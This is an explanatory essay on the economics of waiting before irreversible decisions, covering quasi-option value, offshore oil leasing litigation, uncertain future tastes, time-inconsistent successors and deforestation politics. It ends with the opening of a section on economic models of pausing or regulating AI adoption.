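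These studies test how companies respond to uncertainty about their own profits. They give no reason to expect a mine owner to wait for news about damage that other people will bear, so governments have to decide whether to wait.

### What the OECD tells analysts to do

The OECD advises analysts to draw a decision tree with three branches: develop now, preserve forever, or wait. The analyst works backwards from the later decision. In the manual's example, clearing a forest after waiting yields a total of 140. Keeping it yields 320 if its value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low, so a planner who waits will clear the forest only if its value is low. The planner should develop now only if that is worth more than waiting.

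According to the OECD, estimates are much harder to obtain in environmental economics than in finance. The OECD also sees little sense in asking how large quasi-option value is in general, because what matters is whether the prospect of learning changes a particular decision. An analyst therefore can't look up a standard figure, as one might for the value of a day's fishing. In some cases, including global warming, nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.

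### Offshore oil and the Jewell case

The Department of the Interior draws up five-year plans for leasing the seabed off the United States to oil and gas companies. After the BP oil spill of 2010, critics accused the department of ignoring the value of waiting. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill, Option Value, and the Offshore Drilling Debate* (2012), this omission could cost the public hundreds of billions of dollars. The institute was campaigning for a policy change, so its figure is better read as a warning of a large loss than as a measurement of it.

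Michael Livermore, then the institute's director, made the full argument in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013). He wrote that Interior treats leasing as a now-or-never choice. For the valley, this would mean comparing 25 with zero and overlooking the 30 from waiting. Livermore found that Interior also overlooks the value of waiting when it judges auction bids. If the government could expect 30 by holding a tract back, it should refuse an offer of 25. Oil prices, drilling costs and environmental damage are uncertain, so Livermore concluded that Interior leases too early.

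Livermore did not rely on Hotelling's rule, partly because Interior usually expects oil prices to rise more slowly than the economy grows. In a draft of its plan, it assumed a rise of 2 per cent a year. Delay then costs money, so it is worthwhile only if the information gained is worth more. A lease doesn't force a company to drill immediately, so part of the option to wait survives the sale. But the company then holds that option, and has little reason to wait for information about damage it would not have to pay for.

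The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, challenged the 2012–2017 plan in court, and Livermore argued its case. In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Interior but accepted much of the economics. The judges wrote that drilling becomes cheaper and safer with time, so delay has a "tangible present economic benefit".

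Interior had discussed the value of waiting qualitatively, and had put off leasing in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas off Alaska until late in the plan to gather more information. The Center conceded that the oil industry had no established practice for putting a price on information about environmental impacts. The judges decided that Interior did not have to pioneer one. They called their ruling narrow and added that ignoring a well-established method might have been irrational. One judge dissented, but only over whether the Center had the right to sue.

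Livermore wrote in *Offshore drilling*, published in The Conversation, that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it left the plan in place. That is a fair reading of the opinion, but the ruling also gave Interior little reason to develop a method, because the department had used the lack of one as its excuse.

The court relied on the Jewell ruling again in August 2025, in *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior*. Childs (2025) wrote for the court that Interior could also consider the burden on vulnerable coastal communities without putting a price on it.

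The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) has reconsidered how it judges bids. It had compared them with a "delayed value", a forecast of what a tract would be worth at a later sale. After criticism from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, a BOEM team reviewed the discount rate and the length of the delay, and studied two replacements. A forecast like the delayed value still leaves out the government's freedom to cancel the later sale after bad news. In the valley example, such a forecast would be 10 instead of 30.

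Congress has since removed much of that freedom. A law of July 2025 requires 36 lease sales by 2040, at least 30 of them in the Gulf of Mexico and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. Interior cannot cancel these sales in response to new information unless Congress changes the law. BOEM's *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025) proposes another 34 sales, including one in the Beaufort Sea in 2026 and one in the Chukchi Sea in 2028. It is the first of three proposals, and Interior can still drop areas at later stages. BOEM also argues that leasing encourages companies to explore places that nobody has examined for decades. This is dependent learning, but the companies would mainly learn how much oil is there, not how much damage a spill would do.

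### What the analyst has to specify

In the Jewell case, the D.C. Circuit listed what the Interior Department would have had to estimate. The department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, transport, oceanography and alternative energy, value benefits and harms that nobody yet knew about, and judge how likely later developments were to change them. The court quoted Livermore's own article on the "substantial amount of data" this would take.

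In the valley example, the planner knows what the news will be about, when it will arrive and how to respond to it. For the Chukchi Sea, an analyst would have to name a study, perhaps of how well crews can clean up oil among sea ice. The analyst would then need to know how likely each possible result is, when the study will be finished, and which results would lead Interior to cancel the sale.

Timing alone can decide the matter. Suppose the valley's news has a probability q of arriving before the second decision, and that otherwise the planner learns nothing. Waiting is then worth

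30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

This is more than the 25 from developing now only if q is above 75 per cent. So an analyst who knew every benefit and probability in the valley would still need to know how likely the researchers are to finish on time.

An analyst who cannot estimate q can still report the 75 per cent threshold and let officials judge whether q meets it. Krutilla and Cicchetti used a threshold in the same way for Hells Canyon.

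## Conserving for people whose preferences are unknown

Researchers may be able to predict what an oil spill would do to a fishery, but they cannot ask people born a century from now how much they would mind. Starting in the early 1990s, some economists studied whether not knowing future people's preferences is itself a reason to conserve. Climate change, extinction and nuclear waste had drawn attention to decisions whose costs and benefits fall mostly on future generations.

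In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) present the fullest version of a model they began in 1992. They point out that future people may value nature more than we do, because they better appreciate humanity's relationship with it, or less, because they live in a more synthetic world and like it that way.

A change in tastes differs from a change in circumstances. Horowitz (2000), in *Preferences in the Future*, notes that people whose tastes stay the same will pay more for the environment as they grow richer. If incomes rise by 3 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent of extra income raises willingness to pay by 0.4 per cent, willingness to pay grows by 1.2 per cent a year. Arrow and Fisher's unknown θ could already represent how highly people would come to value wilderness, but their planner learned it like any other fact.

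### How the model works

In the model of Beltratti and colleagues, a society owns a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, and whatever it consumes is gone. Consuming c in a year gives people well-being u(c). At some random date T, tastes change permanently. With probability q, later people get (1 + α)u(c) from the same consumption, and with probability 1 − q they get only (1 − β)u(c). Until that date the planner knows only the probabilities.

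The planner chooses consumption to maximise expected well-being over all time, discounted at a rate δ. If the change comes at T, this is

(discounted well-being up to T) + e^(−δT) · Γ · W(S)

Here S is the stock left at T, and W(S) is the most that people with today's tastes could get from it. Γ (gamma) is the average strength of later tastes compared with today's:

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

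The planner then averages over all the possible dates.

Let λ (lambda) be the yearly chance that tastes change, if they have not changed yet. Let R be what one more unit of the resource is expected to be worth after the change, divided by what it is worth to consume that unit now. The planner then uses up the stock as if the discount rate were

δ − λ(R − 1)

If R is greater than one, the prospect of new tastes has the same effect as lowering the discount rate, and the planner conserves more. The three economists had already described this equivalence in *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), and it holds only under certain conditions. In general R varies over time, so no single discount rate can reproduce the effect. In 2001 Le Kama solved the model explicitly for a standard family of well-being functions and a constant λ, and in that case R is also constant.

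Suppose u(c) is the logarithm of c, the discount rate is 4 per cent and the yearly chance of a change in tastes is also 4 per cent. Later people are equally likely to value the resource twice as much as we do or the same amount, so Γ is 1.5. A planner who ignored the change would use 4 per cent of the remaining stock each year. A planner who allowed for it would use 3.2 per cent, as if tastes were fixed and the discount rate were 3.2 per cent.

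### When uncertainty alone gives no reason to conserve

If later people are equally likely to value the resource 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less, Γ is 1, and the planner should consume as if tastes would never change. Beltratti and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about future tastes is a reason to conserve only if the planner expects tastes to grow stronger on average.

Quasi-option value is zero here because the later decision does not depend on how strong later people's tastes turn out to be. If oil becomes twice as valuable in every future year, nobody gains by moving its consumption from one of those years to another. In the logarithmic example, later people use 4 per cent of the remaining stock each year whatever their tastes. The planner in that example conserves only because of the expected rise in value, and would conserve just as much if tastes were certain to become 1.5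 times as strong.

The valley is different if its later yield depends on what the next generation wants. Suppose development yields 60 if they care little for wilderness and causes a loss of 40 if they treasure it. They would develop only in the first case, so quasi-option value is again 20 and the planner should wait. Beltratti and colleagues write that the 1974 results also required an asymmetry in the possible outcomes. But the valley's planner has reason to wait even without expecting the value of wilderness to rise, as long as the loss would be large enough if people turned out to treasure it.

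Beltratti and colleagues' second model is closer to the valley. In it, people value the stock itself, such as a forest, as well as what they consume from it, and only the value of the stock itself is uncertain. The planner always keeps some forest, but may keep more or less than if tastes were fixed. If people are unlikely enough to become more attached to the forest, the planner keeps less. Beltratti and colleagues suspected but could not prove that this model favours conservation more than their first, because people who turn out to care little for the forest can still consume it.

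### When greener tastes are a reason to use more now

In both versions, the value of consuming a little more does not depend on the state of the environment. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) dropped this assumption in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*. In their model, consumption depletes an environment that slowly regenerates, and people value extra consumption more when the environment is in poor condition.

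A society with a degraded environment and poor prospects should then conserve more as greener tastes become more likely. But a society with a healthy environment and good prospects may do best to consume heavily now, even if it expects its successors to care more about nature. In this model, people who love nature and have plenty of it are already well off, so leaving them a little more adds less to their well-being. If the date when tastes will change is known and far off, the planner barely alters consumption today in either case.

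Hector (2013), in *Accounting for Different Uncertainties*, changed the planner's attitude to risk instead. The usual planner averages well-being across possible outcomes, while Hector's gives extra weight to outcomes in which later people are worse off. This can raise or lower the discount rate, depending on whether the model assigns positive or negative numbers to well-being. If the numbers are positive, people with stronger tastes count as better off, so the planner gives extra weight to the possibility that successors will care little for what they inherit, and leaves them less. If the numbers are negative, people with stronger tastes count as worse off, so the planner leaves more.

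So the advice in both papers depends on whether people who care more about nature are better or worse off than people who care less, given the same environment. Economists can infer people's preferences from their choices, but not how well off one person is compared with another.

### A fact for the planner or a change in someone else

Beltratti and colleagues suggest two readings of their model, which share the same equations but describe different situations for the planner. Tastes may differ from one generation to the next, or someone may discover that part of the environment has a medical use.

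Suppose biologists find a cure in one of the valley's plants. The planner wanted people to be healthy all along and now knows that the valley serves that aim. Anyone with the same aims would draw the same conclusion. If the next generation instead comes to love wilderness, the planner has learned something about them, but this doesn't show that the earlier judgement of the valley was mistaken.

The planner can treat their love of wilderness as news about the valley's value only by already accepting that the valley is worth whatever later people think it is worth. Some planners would not accept this. One who believed that wilderness matters whoever enjoys it might count its loss as 40 in every case. Developing now would then be worth 15 − 40 = −25, and no report about later tastes would change that. (The next generation might still develop the valley, which is a separate problem.)

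A planner who accepts later tastes still has to compare them. Averaging 60 and −40 to get 10 assumes that a unit of gain to people who are indifferent to wilderness counts the same as a unit of loss to people who treasure it. If each unit of that loss instead counts w times as much, developing now is worth 15 + 30 − 20w and waiting is still worth 30, so the planner should wait only if w is above 0.75. The planner cannot determine what w should be just by learning what later people want. Measuring everything in money sets w to one, because it counts every dollar equally, however much it affects a person's well-being.

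The units used to measure the environment can also affect, without anyone noticing, how much one generation's gains count against another's. In one case of Ayong Le Kama and Schubert's model, well-being is −1/(C·Q^φ), where C is consumption, Q is environmental quality and φ (phi) is how much people care about it. If Q is 10, raising φ from 1 to 2 makes extra consumption worth a tenth as much. If an analyst measures the same environment in units a hundred times as large, Q is 0.1, and the same change in taste makes extra consumption worth ten times as much. The choice of units matters only when tastes differ between generations.

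### Tastes that the decision creates

The model also assumes that the planner's choice does not affect what later people want. This is like the assumption of independent learning and can fail in a similar way.

Horowitz gives the example of the passenger pigeon, which became extinct in 1914. Americans would probably fight hard to save it if it were dying out now, but people born after it disappeared hardly miss it. Horowitz argues that people value the natural world as they find it and judge changes from that starting point.

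Suppose the next generation has a 50 per cent chance of treasuring the valley if it stays wild. If the planner develops it, people grow up without wilderness, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. A developed valley then yields 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50 on average, and developing now appears to be worth 65, against 30 for waiting. A fall from 50 to 45 per cent would be enough to make the two options equal. Developing appears better because it produces people who value the wild valley less, not because the planner has discovered that the valley was worth little.

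Horowitz also shows how adaptation can undermine a sensible plan to wait. Environmental quality is 3 and has an even chance of falling to 2. If it falls, a policy that costs 5 per cent of income would leave it at 2.5 instead of 2, whether the policy-maker adopts the policy before or after the fall. By today's standards, waiting and acting only if quality falls scores 11,612.5, acting now scores 11,450, and never acting scores 11,400.

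The policy-maker therefore waits. If quality falls, the policy-maker gets used to the lower level and judges the policy from there. Doing nothing then scores 6,000 and acting scores 5,985, so the policy-maker never acts, even though the information arrived in time and the option is still open. A policy-maker who foresaw this would adopt the policy at once.

A decision to protect the environment can also make people value it more. In *Endogenous preference for non-market goods in carbon abatement decision*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed that people come to value goods such as clean water and biodiversity more highly as their government cuts more emissions. Adding this assumption to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, raised the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide) from $124 to $139 in 2020 and from $1,981 to $2,331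 in 2100.

Wang and colleagues saw that a planner in such a model could raise measured well-being by giving people whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy. They considered this both a moral and a practical problem. To prevent it, they calculated the best policy with tastes held fixed, adjusted the tastes to fit that policy, and repeated the calculation.

This stops the planner from choosing tastes because they are easy to satisfy, but it does not determine which tastes should count, so in the valley it can support either decision. If the analyst starts with the tastes of people who grew up with a wild valley, waiting is worth 30 and developing 25, so the valley stays wild and people keep those tastes. If the analyst starts with the tastes of people who grew up without it, developing is worth 65 and waiting 54, so the planner develops the valley and those tastes persist.

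### Whether to defer to later preferences

The simplest argument for deferring is that later people will have to live with the result. Present tastes are also a poor guide over long periods. Beltratti and colleagues observe that people in industrial countries came to value clean air, rainforests and biodiversity much more within a few decades. A planner who had treated the earlier tastes as final would have destroyed things the same countries soon wanted to protect.

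How far the present generation should defer to later preferences also depends on what it wants for its successors. Horowitz distinguishes caring about their overall well-being from caring that they have particular things, such as forests. People who care only about overall well-being should value a forest at what their successors would pay for it. People who want their successors to have forests may preserve one even if those successors would rather have the money. Economists usually assume that people care about overall well-being, but Horowitz calls the present generation "sovereign", meaning that it chooses how far to follow later preferences.

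The main argument against deferring is that people adapt to what they have lost. If a planner counts only the preferences people hold after a loss, almost any gradual destruction of nature can look acceptable. But adaptation has limits. Horowitz mentions Hetch Hetchy, a dammed canyon in California that some people want to restore, although plans to remove the dam had not been carried out.

One compromise is to defer only to people who know both alternatives. People who live near a wild valley can usually see developed land elsewhere, whereas people who have never seen wilderness cannot judge what they are missing. That favours keeping some valleys wild, but it doesn't show that this valley is worth the 15 that the planner gives up by waiting. The rule also isn't neutral, because people may love a valley only because they grew up beside it, and a planner who gives their preferences more authority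 is still judging which preferences deserve it.

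## When the later decision-maker has different aims

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that the same planner makes both the present and the later decision. The present generation can decide how far to follow later people's preferences, but it will not make the later decisions. A later decision-maker with different aims may not act on new information as the first planner would, and waiting can then lose its value or even do harm.

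### The 1974 formula with two decision-makers

Let a(θ) be the later decider's choice on learning θ, with 0 for leaving the land wild and 1 for developing it. For the first planner, waiting is now worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[B₂(a(θ), θ)]

With a single planner, the last term is E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]. When the later decision-maker has different aims, the term still measures benefits to the first planner, but the later decision-maker chooses between the two uses. Its value cannot exceed the single-planner value, because no choice yields more than the better of the two uses, but it can fall below the value of waiting without news. Quasi-option value is never negative for a single planner, who can always ignore the news, but it can be negative here because the first planner cannot make the later decision-maker ignore it.

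Suppose the later decider develops the valley with probability g after good news and with probability h after bad news. Waiting is then worth

½(60g) − ½(40h) = 30g − 20h

If the later decision-maker shares the planner's aims, they develop only after good news, and the value to the planner is 30, as before. If they always develop, the value is 10, and if they never develop, it is zero. If they profit from exactly what the planner counts as a loss, they develop only after bad news, and the value is −20.

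Now suppose the later decider follows the evidence with probability m and otherwise develops regardless. Waiting is worth

30m + 10(1 − m) = 10 + 20m

Waiting is worth more than the 25 from developing now only if m is above 0.75. At lower values the planner should develop at once, even though the news is free, accurate and on time. If m is zero, someone will develop the valley whatever the planner does, and waiting only gives up the first-period gain of 15. A smaller first-period gain lowers the threshold, so if the gain were 5, any m above 0.25 would justify waiting.

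The threshold is the same as for research that may arrive too late, because a report can't improve the decision if it is unfinished or ignored. The two risks also compound. If the report has an 85 per cent chance of arriving on time and the later decision-maker has an 85 per cent chance of following it, waiting is worth about 24.5, so the planner should develop now.

A difference in aims matters only if it leads to a different choice. Suppose the loss of 40 consists of a profit of 20 and environmental damage of 60, and the later decision-maker counts only a fraction f of the damage. After bad news, developing is worth 20 − 60f to this person. They will leave the valley alone if f is above one third. A later decision-maker who cares half as much about the environment as the planner will therefore make the same choices as the planner, and waiting is worth the full 30. If f is below one third,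 waiting is worth only 10.

The planner and the later decision-maker may also disagree about the facts. *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen 2017) models a person who ranks sources of information knowing that someone else, with different preferences or beliefs, will use them to choose. A later decision-maker who shares the planner's aims but distrusts the biologists would also have a low m.

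### Impatience that shifts with time

The later decision-maker can have different aims even when they are the same person who made the earlier decision. Many people would rather have two apples in 101 days than one in 100 days, but would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow. When day 100 arrives, they no longer want to follow their plan. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent, and use the term "hyperbolic discounting" for this pattern of discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future.

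Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, a working paper published the following year, added this kind of impatience to the trigger rule for investment. They treat an entrepreneur as a series of "selves". Each year there is a chance λ that a new self takes over. The present self discounts at a constant rate, but multiplies anything received after the takeover by a further weight k, which is less than one. A "sophisticated" entrepreneur, who knows that later selves will be just as impatient, invests when the project's value reaches

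I·b / (b − 1), where b = kβ₁ + (1 − k)β₂

Here I is the cost, β₁ is the β from the ordinary trigger rule, and β₂ is that β recalculated with λ added to the discount rate and the project's expected growth unchanged.

In the earlier example of the trigger rule, the discount rate was 4 per cent, expected growth was zero and volatility was 20 per cent, so β₁ was 2 and the trigger was twice the cost. If λ is 8 per cent and k is one half, β₂ is 3 and b is 2.5, so the sophisticated entrepreneur invests at 1.67 times the cost. A "naive" entrepreneur, who wrongly expects later selves to carry out today's plan, waits slightly longer, until 1.68 times the cost. The sophisticated entrepreneur invests sooner because waiting leaves the option to later selves who are not expected to follow that plan.

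These results assume that the investor receives the whole payoff at once. If a project pays out over many years, most of the income goes to later selves, and the present self has less reason to pay for it. With the same numbers, the sophisticated entrepreneur then waits until the project's value, at ordinary discounting, is three times its cost. Grenadier and Wang suggest that developers who build offices to sell will build too early, while those who build to rent out will be more cautious. Shifting impatience thus hastens an irreversible act if the benefits come early and the costs late, as when someone clears a forest for timber.

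*Optimal Conservation Policy Under Imperfect Intergenerational Altruism* (Di Corato, 2011) applies the same mathematics to a forest that three generations own in turn. Each year the forest provides amenities, such as recreation and flood control, whose value fluctuates at random. The generation that clears the forest keeps all the revenue, and its successors lose the amenities. Each generation gives the well-being of all later ones a weight below one relative to its own.

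With the same discount rate, volatility, λ and k as above, and no expected growth in the amenity value, a perfectly altruistic society clears the forest when the value of a year of amenities falls to 2 per cent of the revenue from clearing. If it ignored the value of waiting, it would clear at 4 per cent. A first generation that cares only half as much about its successors, and naively trusts them to follow its wishes, clears at 3.7 per cent, almost as early as the altruistic society would if it ignored the value of waiting. Sophisticated generations clear even earlier. Di Corato shows that the altruistic policy would be better for every generation, but no generation can achieve it without some way of committing the others.

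### When free information does harm

A planner who distrusts the later decision-maker may prefer that no new information arrives. Suppose clearing a forest brings a benefit of 15 immediately and an expected cost of 31 one period later, and each of two successive planners gives half weight to all benefits and costs after their own period. For the first planner, clearing now is worth 15 − 15.5 = −0.5, so they leave the forest alone. Without new information, the second planner will face the same figures and leave it alone too.

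Now suppose a study will show, before the second decision, whether the cost is 29 or 33, with equal probability. If it is 29, clearing is worth 15 − 14.5 = 0.5 to the second planner, who goes ahead. The first planner gives half weight to both the gain and the cost of that decision, and so values it at −7. Because this outcome has a probability of one half, waiting is worth −3.5. The first planner will therefore clear the forest today, at a loss of 0.5, to prevent the second from clearing it tomorrow. This reverses the irreversibility effect, since the prospect of free information leads to an irreversible act that nobody would otherwise have chosen.

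A more informative study would restore the usual result. If it could show whether the cost is zero or 62, the second planner would clear only when the cost is zero. The first planner would value waiting at 3.75 and leave the forest alone for now.

Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo derived this pattern in *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*. If postponing an investment reveals a lot, waiting has a positive information value and people invest only in worthwhile projects. If it reveals little, the information value of waiting is negative and people may knowingly invest at a loss. Brocas and Carrillo suggested applying the model to environmental destruction and the loss of endangered species. The model is abstract, so it shows that such haste can be rational but not that it explains any particular extinction.

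In *On Rush and Procrastination* (Brocas and Carrillo, 1999), the opportunity never expires, so there is always another self to come. The same person in the same circumstances may then either wait or rush, depending on what they expect later selves to do. Someone who trusts later selves to be patient has no reason to hurry, while someone who expects them to rush would rather take the benefit now. Every self is better off with the patient outcome. In a review of this research, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) add that a person who can choose whether to learn may do best to avoid even free information.

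*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) examines whether such a difference in aims could justify opposing research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by injecting sulphur into the stratosphere. In the paper's model, the first generation decides whether to find out if the technology is safe. The second decides how much to cut emissions, and can do the research itself in time for the third, which lives with the climate and decides whether to use the technology.

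In their illustration, each generation gives the next one's costs a weight of 0.55, which corresponds to 2 per cent a year over 30 years. But when the first generation compares the third with the second, it gives the third a weight of 0.97, or 0.1 per cent a year. The first generation therefore wants the second to do more for the third than the second will want to.

Suppose the second generation can prevent severe warming by spending 10. If it does not, the third will suffer damage of 40, which geoengineering would reduce to 15 if it is safe. There is an even chance that it is unsafe, in which case the third generation will know this from research and not use it. If the second generation doesn't know whether geoengineering is safe, it expects damage of 27.5, weights this by 0.55 to get about 15, and spends the 10. If it knows that geoengineering is safe, it counts the damage as only 8.25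 and spends nothing. The first generation would count that same damage as 14.6, so it would prefer that the second spend the 10. For the first generation, the later costs are 10 without early research and an average of 12.3 with it, so it should oppose early research even if it is free.

If the second generation doesn't know whether geoengineering is safe, it has to cut emissions. But Quaas and colleagues find that this argument against research holds only if discounting is inconsistent and cutting emissions reduces the risk of severe warming in a particular way. Otherwise, the extra cuts the second generation makes if it learns that geoengineering is unsafe can make up for the cuts it abandons if it learns that geoengineering is safe. In their main model, the second condition requires that enough spending could reduce the risk to zero. With another standard formula for the risk, free research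 is always worthwhile.

They conclude that two common objections to the research, that it makes deployment more likely and that it weakens efforts to cut emissions, are not sufficient by themselves. In their model, the first generation should sometimes support the research even when both objections are true. This seems a fair reading of their results, though inconsistent discounting may be common in public decisions, because it can arise merely from averaging the preferences of citizens who are each consistent. If one citizen gives each successive generation 0.9 times the weight of the one before and another gives it 0.3 times, their average weights are 0.6 for the next generation and 0.45 for the one after. The average weight is therefore multiplied by 0.6 at the first step and by 0.75 at the second.

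Quaas and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Timo Goeschl and colleagues (2013), in which the later generation is keener on geoengineering than the first thinks it should be. The first generation may then refuse to "arm the future" with the technology, but only if that bias is strong and the technology is expensive enough to develop.

### Governments that expect to lose office

Governments change more often than generations do, and the next government may belong to the other party. *The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2023) models a series of governments that each decide how much of a forest to clear and how much to leave to the next. No government in the model learns anything new, so the model isolates the effect of expecting someone else to decide.

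A party in office can spend some of the revenue from clearing land on itself, so it gains more from clearing the land than it would if its opponents cleared it. Leaving trees standing is worthwhile only if they are likely to stay standing. If the party expects its successor to clear many of them, it may as well clear more itself while it can benefit from the revenue. Its successor reasons the same way about the next government.

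If governments expect all their successors to clear one percentage point more of the forest in each term, today's government clears more by

s = (D/c) · (1 − p)Δ / [1 − D(1 − x)]

percentage points. Here Δ is the extra benefit of clearing while in office, p is the probability that the party will be in office in any later term, x is the share of the forest that each government clears, D is the discount factor for one term and c measures how fast the cost of clearing rises. The effect disappears if the party is certain to stay in office or gains nothing extra from being there.

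Harstad roughly calibrates the model to deforestation in Brazil, where governments oversaw the loss of between 1 and 3 per cent of the forest per four-year term over two decades. The calibration puts p at about one seventh and s at about 0.69. With these values, if something directly leads a government to clear one more hectare, the government expects more clearing later and so clears another 0.69 hectares, then 0.48, and so on, for a total of about 3.2 hectares. If the party were certain to stay in office, clearing would fall from 2 per cent per term to 0.5 per cent. Harstad calls this a very first attempt at calibration, so the size of the multiplier is much less certain than its direction.

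The same feedback could operate in the valley. The chance m that a later decider will follow the evidence may depend on whether that person trusts the next decider. A small loss of trust could then push m below 0.75 and lead the first planner to develop.

Governments with different aims can clear more forest than any of them wants. In one of Harstad's examples, two parties are equally likely to hold office and gain nothing extra from clearing the land themselves. One would ideally clear nothing and the other 30 per cent of the forest per term. In equilibrium, the first clears 8 per cent when in office and the second 33 per cent. The greener party clears land because the other would soon clear much of what it saved. The other party exceeds its ideal because it expects the greener party to leave too many trees standing, which makes it value the forest it hands over less.

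Some evidence fits the model. Harstad cites Paul Collier's account of ministers in a transitional government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who expected about three years in office. They signed generous contracts with mining and other extraction companies in return for immediate bonuses. Harstad also cites Bohn and Deacon (2000), who found that insecure ownership reduces forests but does not necessarily speed up oil production, which requires a large investment first. This finding matches Grenadier and Wang's contrast between quick and slow payoffs. None of this evidence tests whether governments clear land because of what they expect their successors to do, rather than because short-lived governments tend to be corrupt or weak.

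### What it costs to bind a successor

A permanent ban on developing the valley would take the second decision away from the later decision-maker, but it would also make both g and h zero. Waiting would then be worth nothing, compared with 10 if the valley is left to someone who will certainly develop it. Similarly, Di Corato leaves commitment devices out of the forest model because they would remove the flexibility that gives the option its value.

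A conditional rule can do better. If a law allows development only after a favourable report, and the courts enforce it, waiting is worth the full 30. But legislators would have to define "favourable" in advance, and the most important news may concern something they did not anticipate.

Many real safeguards, such as a two-thirds vote requirement, make all development harder, and they are useful only if they distinguish well enough between good and bad development. Suppose the later decider would always develop after good news and has a 40 per cent chance of developing after bad news. Waiting is worth 30 − 8 = 22, so the planner should develop now. If a two-thirds rule cuts the chance of development after bad news to 10 per cent but also cuts the chance after good news to 80 per cent, waiting is still worth 24 − 2 = 22. If the chance after good news falls only to 95 per cent, waiting is worth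 28.5 − 2 = 26.5 and becomes the better choice.

A generation can also leave its successors something they cannot easily use up. Gerlagh and Liski (2011), in *Public investment as commitment*, show that a generation that cares more about the distant future than its immediate successors do may accept a lower return on long-lived public assets, such as infrastructure or a protected environment, than on ordinary capital. Suppose capital doubles in value each generation, and the second generation saves half of any extra output and gives the third, relative to itself, only half the weight that the first would like. Ordinary capital turns 1 into 4 over two generations, but the first generation would accept a durable asset that turns 1 into 3, because the second generation cannot easily consume it.

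Another remedy is to pay the later decider not to develop. Someone who counts none of the environmental damage gains 20 by developing the valley after bad news, so a payment of slightly more than 20 would prevent it. The planner expects to pay half the time, at an average cost of 10. If the payment is a real loss to the planner, waiting is worth only 20, and it is better to develop now. If the planner regards it as a transfer between citizens, waiting is still worth 30.

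Harstad shows that irreversibility puts conservation donors at a disadvantage. A donor has to pay every government in turn to leave a hectare of forest standing, while a farm lobby pays only once to have it cleared. A government that doubts it will return to office cares little about payments to its successors. When p is one seventh, each dollar the lobby stands to gain has 3.7 times as much influence as each dollar the donor stands to lose. If half of the cleared forest grew back by the next term, the ratio would be 2.7, and if all of it did, the two would have equal influence.

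The donor can reduce this disadvantage by promising to spend future payments on public goods, which a party enjoys even in opposition. With p at one seventh, this is better than paying the government directly if a dollar of public goods is worth more than about 27 cents to the parties. If the lobby is likely to outlast the government, paying the lobby may be better still.

Such promises are hard to keep, because at any moment the donor gets more conservation by paying whoever is in office. They also reduce the donor's freedom to spend the money elsewhere if a different forest turns out to matter more. Payments that reach only the greener party can backfire by widening the gap between the two parties' policies, which gives the other party more reason to clear land while it is in office.

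Norway paid Brazil $1.2 billion for reducing deforestation between 2005 and 2012. The funding stopped in 2019, after the two governments disagreed about how much control Brazil should have over the money. A government deciding in 2012 whether to protect a forest could not have counted on payments to its successors after 2019.

### Those who never decide

Unlike foreign governments, which can at least offer money, the animals in the valley cannot pay, lobby or vote in either period, so waiting protects them only to the extent that the later decision-maker's objective includes their losses. Suppose the environmental damage of 60 after bad news falls entirely on the animals. A later decision-maker who gives their losses a weight above one third will spare the valley, but one who gives them a weight of 0.3 will develop it, as would one who gives them no weight.

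In the forest models, animals matter only through the benefits people get from the forest. The generations in Di Corato's model value the forest's amenities, and the parties and donor in Harstad's model benefit from the trees left standing. A donor who pays for stored carbon protects a forest's animals as long as that forest is the cheapest place to store it. If a plantation becomes cheaper, the donor can keep paying for carbon without protecting the animals.

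Information can also harm those whose interests the later decider ignores. Suppose animals would lose 60 from any development, and the only unknown is the price of timber. Depending on that price, the later decider would gain 50 or lose 60 from development, with equal probability. Without a forecast, development has an expected loss of 5, so the later decider leaves the valley alone. With an accurate forecast, the later decider develops the valley half the time, and on average gains 25 while the animals lose 30. As Arrow and Fisher's theorem implies, the information has positive value, but only for the person who makes the choice.

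This also changes the case for a permanent ban. A ban prevents the planner from developing the valley if later information favors development, but the animals gain nothing from that option. Someone acting only for the animals would prefer a ban to any arrangement that leaves the decision open, unless repealing the ban would be easier than losing the later decision-maker's goodwill. A planner who also cares about people still has to weigh the animals' safety against the value of flexibility.

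Animals also need protection from every later decision-maker. If each new government has a 90 per cent chance of giving them enough weight to spare the valley, the valley has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten governments. Krutilla made a similar point in 1967 about an agency that sides with the majority at each site in turn.

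## Models of AI adoption under learning, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that researchers could agree on safety rules. Arrow and Fisher had asked a similar question about wild land, which was whether a society that expects to learn more about a danger should hold back until it does. Economists have since built several models of that question for AI. The models lead to different recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about whether society learns by waiting or by using the technology.

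### Learning by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, circulated the first of these models in July 2023. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at a random date, and from then on the technology will do more damage in each sector than its output is worth. Society will then want to drop it, but some sectors may be unable to. For example, schools may find it impossible to stop students from using language models, even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

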